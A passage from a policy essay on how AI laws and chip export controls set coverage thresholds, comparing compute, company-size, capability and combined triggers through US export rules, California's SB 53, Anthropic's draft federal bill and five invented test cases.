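| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the second rule. Its TPP is 1.3 per cent below the lower band's limit of 2,400, and its density is just under 3.2. The company also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 graphics card for Chinese gamers, with a TPP of about 4,700 instead of 5,300. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centres.

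The 2023 rule restricted training more than the first rule did. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance, whereas the H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's, a real loss for anyone training a model. But the 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the standard H100. A chip running a language model has to read the active parameters for each new token, so memory speed often determines how fast it generates text. The H20 was therefore much better suited to running models than its total processing performance suggested.

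### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. That summer officials reversed course and agreed to grant licences. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

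The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials again seem to have set the limit just above an existing product's TPP. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20. A company could now apply to sell China a far better chip than the one Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2023 rule. The government raised the limit because it had changed its view of how much computing power China should have, not because it had discovered that the older limit was too low.

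The 2026 rule sets many conditions besides chip performance. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total TPP of the exports can't exceed half the total that the company has shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and the exporter must list any companies from China and certain other countries that will use the chips remotely. Two of these conditions concern the amount of computing power and who uses it, which can't be determined from a single chip's specifications.

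An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also tried to limit quantities. Issued in January 2025, it would have allowed many countries 790 million TPP each, about 50,000 H100 chips, through 2027. It also covered the parameters of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

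### End users and end uses

American export law has rules about buyers and uses as well as a list of controlled products. An exporter may need a licence for a product below the performance limit if it knows that the buyer is on a list of restricted organisations or will use the product for a prohibited purpose. "Knowing" includes being aware that either is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

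The 1996 computer rules set a limit for tier 3 countries of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. This matched the government's real concern better than a single limit, but exporters had to decide who was military, which GAO thought particularly difficult in China. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Russia reportedly evaded the controls to put 16 IBM computers in a nuclear weapons centre. The government ended the separate military limit in 2000. By January 2002 it had about 700 inspections outstanding, some for computers so ordinary that it no longer controlled them.

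The October 2022 rules added an end-use control for supercomputers in China. A supplier needs a licence even for ordinary parts if it knows they will go into a machine that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within a set volume. A company complained to the bureau that a buyer could quietly upgrade a smaller machine past that figure after the sale. What the supplier knows at the time of sale may therefore not match what the buyer eventually does.

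A buyer's location can also be misleading. The 2023 rule required a licence for controlled chips going to a company headquartered in China, even if the data centre was elsewhere. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed this in May 2026 because exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the diffusion framework. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

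### Remote access

A Chinese company that couldn't import H100 chips could legally rent thousands of them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over the internet, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau said in October 2023 that such rentals might undermine its controls, but it did not act until 2026.

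Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, at one data centre or several that work as a unit. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above that threshold after the chips arrive. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies.

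At 15,824 TPP each, 12 million TPP is about 758 H100 chips. If a customer used that many for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it could perform:

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the export rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not the total, so a Chinese developer could exceed 10^25 by renting the same chips for a few more weeks. It might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators without any of them crossing the export rule's threshold, although training one model across separate companies' data centres would be much harder.

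Critics have also questioned how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was the first bureau rule they had seen that the bureau did not write. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

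### When a higher number was enough

When computers simply got faster, officials could keep the same metric and raise the limit. They did this seven times between 1992 and 2002, although none of the three limits set between July 1999 and August 2000 lasted more than seven months. Raising the limit was not enough when people began to combine or design hardware differently. The MTOPS formula could not distinguish a specialised supercomputer from a cluster of cheap processors at any limit, and no TPP limit would have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips abroad.

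The MTOPS formula lasted about 14 years, while the combined test of October 2022 lasted 13 months. One reason for the difference is that computer companies under the MTOPS formula had little to gain from designing a special product for a controlled market. China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004, so companies mostly sold their standard machines and lobbied for higher limits. Nvidia had more to gain, because China accounted for a fifth or more of its data-centre revenue before the chip controls. It designed separate products for China, and each one kept the features that the limits at the time didn't restrict.

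The record of computer and chip controls, like that of the encryption limits, applies most directly to a law that would ban AI training above a certain number of operations. A developer could respond by relying more on distillation or inference compute, much as Nvidia responded to export limits by reducing data exchange in the A800 and keeping memory speed in the H20. If developers moved work outside the training run, legislators would need to measure something other than training operations, not just lower the threshold.

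## Developer size, combined triggers and who updates the rule

A developer can move work out of the training run, but it can't easily hide that it spends billions of dollars on AI. Some researchers would therefore make the company the unit of regulation. Others would combine several units in one law, or let an agency change the trigger as the technology changes. Most recent proposals use more than one of these approaches.

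### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for regulating the company. Its sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. Covered companies' duties would extend to how they train, test, guard and use all their models. The proposal addresses only risks from the most advanced AI, not those from narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims.

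Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model because they think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. American law regulates banks largely as institutions but approves drugs one at a time. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security, and neither failure is a property of a model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can supply unpublished facts about making pathogens. The comparison with banks is less apt for open-weight models, which leave their maker's control much as drugs do.

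A company trigger avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient architecture, then trains a new model with it and stays below the compute threshold. Under a compute rule, legislators must decide whether the new model's origin makes it covered, a question that doesn't arise under a company rule. A company rule could also have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face incident, whatever its training compute. It also avoids a problem with capability rules, which discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities if their duties begin only when they find one.

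A rule based on developer spending would still depend partly on architecture and intended capability. The sample text defines which spending counts by referring to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", broad training data and the aim of human-like reasoning. Accountants would also have to decide how much of a cloud bill or an engineer's salary went to that work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need much less updating than one based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products. Inflation is a smaller problem than progress in training methods. At 3 per cent a year, it would take about a quarter off the real value of a $500 million threshold in ten years, while the compute needed for a given ability may fall threefold or more in a single year. But that fall in compute also affects a company trigger. The rule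 may still cover the companies most likely to reach a dangerous ability first, while more and more companies below the threshold become able to copy that ability.

### California's revenue test

SB 53 already uses company size, but only in combination with compute. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version set the figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns.

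Both groups must publish a short transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send summaries about internal use to the state. Anthropic supported this division when it endorsed the bill, arguing that start-ups and smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models".

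That is usually true, but there are important exceptions. Anthropic itself released Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of its day, in March 2024, after earning roughly $100 million at most in revenue the year before. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI and two colleagues, raised $1 billion within three months without a product. A revenue test misses companies like these while they are building their first powerful models. A spending test usually reaches them sooner, particularly if it counts planned spending, because AI developers spend heavily before they sell much.

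Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from escaping the test by moving its research into a small subsidiary. It has no effect on an independent company founded by former employees, as Anthropic was in 2021, even if they take most of the relevant expertise with them. It also doesn't help with a small company that copies a larger one's model through distillation.

The test can also be too broad, because it counts all of a company's revenue. A telephone company that trains one large, mediocre model would count as a large frontier developer, even though a well-funded AI laboratory with no customers would not.

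### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as which tests it uses. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on developers that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, as Sam McCandlish disclosed, the law's duties for individual frontier models do not apply to those models, despite the company's large revenue.

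Suppose each of two tests covers 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 80% | 20% |
| Both tests ("and") | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| At least one test ("or") | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% |

In practice, rich companies tend to train large models, so the tests' errors are not independent, and adding the second test changes the results less than it does in the table. Requiring a model to meet both tests still spares more harmless models and misses more dangerous ones, and requiring it to meet either one does the reverse.

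A filter followed by a closer examination is also an "and" rule, so the filter should be broad. Heim and Koessler advise attaching only light duties to compute, which keeps the burden of a broad filter manageable. In the usual design for a combined law, compute determines which models a developer must test, the test results determine which safeguards are required, and separate rules govern uses such as hiring. The EU AI Act and its code of practice already contain rough versions of all three parts.

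An early version of California's SB 1047 tried something similar in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the bill covered models above 10^26 operations, and also smaller models if their developers expected them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. A developer could claim an exemption if it determined that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. The performance clause would have kept the law up to date as training methods improved. However, developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one, because nobody had yet released a model above 10^26 operations. Legislators later removed the exemption and added the $100 million training cost requirement.

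The rules on use also need limits. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to HB 1709, a Texas bill under active consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influences decisions such as hiring. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before posting a job advert on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Colorado's new statute avoids this by excluding advertising.

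### The dispute over Anthropic's federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, combines compute with company size. It covers developers that build models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

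David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals.

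The framework's size tests address much of this charge. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would have no duties, even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. McCandlish's disclosure also suggests that many leading models are much closer to 10^25 than Sacks supposes. But the word "eventually" is partly justified. As computing gets cheaper, the 10^25 threshold will exclude fewer companies, and coverage will depend mostly on the size tests. These could then cover successful companies that are not at the frontier, such as Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, which reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and trains its own coding models. Whether Anysphere should have the same duties as OpenAI depends on what its models can do, which neither size test measures.

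Anthropic partly expects this problem. The framework says a capability threshold may make sense later, but for a different reason: dangerous models may take less compute to train.

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too weak, mostly in its duties and powers. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that these limits might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan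 House bill introduced in July.

One of these criticisms applies to any combined rule that relies on tests. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or a licence, and accept payment from the laboratory they assess. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had identified this danger in its own framework in June. It suggested exploring licences, having agencies rate evaluators, and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random.

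Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino promised to revise the wording on which state laws the bill would override, and to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators. Cimino defended a role for the courts as protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power. The damage thresholds came from California law, and Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and argues that in an emergency the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards, especially since the government's only source of information may be an evaluator chosen by the laboratory.

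### Who changes the trigger

Every combined rule still contains numbers that will go out of date. Legislators can update them or give someone else the power to do so.

| Rule or proposal | Who updates the trigger | Method |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Delegated act, which the Parliament or member states can veto |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A new Board of Frontier Models | Regulations |
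| SB 53, earlier draft | California's attorney general | Regulations |
| SB 53, as passed | California Legislature | New legislation, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Anthropic's framework | A federal agency reviews the criteria at least once a year | Possibly regulations, with safeguards |
| Center for Data Innovation's proposal | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A regularly updated definition based on capability |

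California's legislators twice considered letting officials redefine who is covered, but the law they passed only lets officials advise. The first report from the California Department of Technology is due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists.

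The department's remit is also narrow. It must advise on how to keep the term "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A small model that reaches a dangerous ability two years after the leaders is not at the frontier, so the yearly review may never cover it.

Waiting for the legislature takes time. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would usually become law in January 2028 at the earliest. If the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and tenfold a year, a threshold that was right on the day of the recommendation would be three to ten times too high on the day it took effect. An EU delegated act normally takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the member states object within three months. Over three months, the same rates of progress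 would make the figure only about 1.3 to 1.8 times too high:

3^(1/4) ≈ 1.3 and 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8

The Commission would need more time to prepare the act, and it hasn't yet used its power to change the 10^25 threshold. Article 51(3) may not make the decision easy because, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, it lists improvements in both algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, and these can conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more developers cross it.

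Frequent changes to the threshold make it harder for companies to plan. A developer might begin a six-month training run below the threshold and be above a new, lower one before the run ends. An agency could reduce the problem by announcing each new threshold several months ahead and applying it only to training runs that start later. It could still apply the new threshold to models from earlier runs if tests show they are dangerous, since their developers have a weaker claim to an exemption.

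Whoever has the power to update the rule can also use it for other purposes. The recent revisions of chip export rules show that an agency can change a threshold quickly, and that a new government can change it for reasons of policy rather than technology. Companies also have reasons to influence the threshold. Those above it may want it raised, while the largest might accept costly rules that hold back smaller competitors, as Sacks suspects.

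The Center for Data Innovation's proposal has an advantage in expertise but runs a high risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The federal centre would develop the definition in consultation with the private sector. The companies know most about which tests still work, and they could steer the choice towards tests their models fail. Lobbying can also change a fixed number in a statute, and opponents of SB 53 won a higher revenue threshold before it passed, but a legislature amends a bill in public. An agency could provide some of that openness by publishing its reasons, its test results and the companies' submissions. California's technology department has said it may publish the responses it collected on SB 53 with the senders' names.

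A formula in the statute would leave less room for lobbying. For example, the statute could reset the threshold each January to a tenth of the largest training run reported so far, like the relative threshold in Kumar and Manning's forecast. The agency would then only have to check developers' figures. But the threshold would rise as leading developers used more compute, even if smaller runs were becoming more dangerous.

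### California's November proposals

Two publications in November 2026 took different approaches to scope. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It supports the law's basic method, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The main purpose at this stage is to produce evidence, which suits a law that starts with a small number of well-resourced developers.

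Eight days later the Governor of California announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Taken literally, the baseline would apply regardless of compute or revenue. It would therefore cover small developers with dangerous models, but a five-person company that adapts a model to sort invoices would also need independent testing. The legislature could avoid this by making the baseline very light for most companies, for example a short screening test. The cap on self-improvement would attach to a method of research, so company size need not matter there either.

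California has begun building the system of evaluators that either approach needs. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. The wider recommendations need further legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

Regulatory capture is hard to avoid because few people understand frontier AI well enough to set a threshold, and companies and regulators both recruit from that group. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Dean Ball has moved to OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, while Michael Chen now works for the state office that receives incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

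### Five cases under five rules

Suppose a legislature is choosing among four simple rules. An architecture rule covers models trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. A compute rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A capability rule covers models that can give real help with a weapon of mass destruction or break into well-protected computers. A deployment rule covers software used to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

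The alternative is a combined rule with four parts:

- A developer must notify the regulator and run short tests if a model used more than 10^25 operations, or if the developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
- If the tests find a dangerous ability, the developer must protect and contain the model and pay for an outside evaluation, even before release.
- The deployment rule applies as well, whichever model the software uses.
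- The regulator can designate a model below the thresholds if it has evidence of a dangerous ability.

The five cases are invented:

1. **A distilled model.** A start-up trains 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, many of them written by a leading model. That takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations, not counting the work of writing the tokens. The model is almost as good at hacking as its teacher.
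2. **An unreleased frontier model.** A leading laboratory uses 3 × 10^26 operations, including long reinforcement learning, and keeps the model for its own research. It is an expert hacker.
3. **A biology model.** A university group uses 2 × 10^23 operations to train a model on genes and proteins. It can suggest changes that make a virus spread more easily.
4. **A hiring model.** A software company trains 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and sells the model to employers to rank applicants.
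5. **A large, unremarkable model.** A telephone company uses 2 × 10^26 operations and outdated methods. The model answers customers' questions and performs like leading models of two years ago, with no dangerous abilities.

| Case | Architecture | Compute | Capability | Deployment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | No | No | Yes, if someone tests it | No | Only if the regulator designates it |
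| Unreleased frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, before release |
| Biology model | No | No | Yes, if someone tests it | No | Only if the regulator designates it |
| Hiring model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, under the deployment rule |
| Large, unremarkable model | No | Yes | No | No | Notification and short tests only |

The compute rule does worst here, because it misses three models that pose a risk and covers the one that doesn't. The capability rule is right in four cases, but only on the table's assumption that every model has been tested and that the tests worked. A start-up or university might never run these tests unless a law required them, and enforcing that requirement for everyone would be expensive.

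Existing laws have similar gaps. SB 53 would not cover the biology model even if it were a thousand times larger, because a "foundation model" must have broad training data and be designed for general use. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 would have covered it, because the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological sequences. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause. The telephone company would face SB 53's heaviest duties if its total revenue exceeded $500 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt the company unless it earned a great deal from AI or spent a great deal on it. The framework would cover only the unreleased model among the five.

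The legislature could improve the combined rule by restoring both lost provisions as filters. A developer would then have to run the short tests if it trained a model mainly on the outputs of a covered model, or used more than 10^23 operations on biological data. The start-up and the university group would have to run the tests without a decision by the regulator. However, many harmless models would also have to be tested, and the start-up might conceal where its training text came from.

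If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, a developer could match the unreleased frontier model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The combined rule would still cover the new model, but the compute rule would not. After another tenfold fall, the developer would need only 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both compute thresholds. The combined rule would then cover a leading laboratory's version because of the company's spending, but a start-up with the same model would have to run the tests only if it had used distillation or the regulator had already found out what the model could do.
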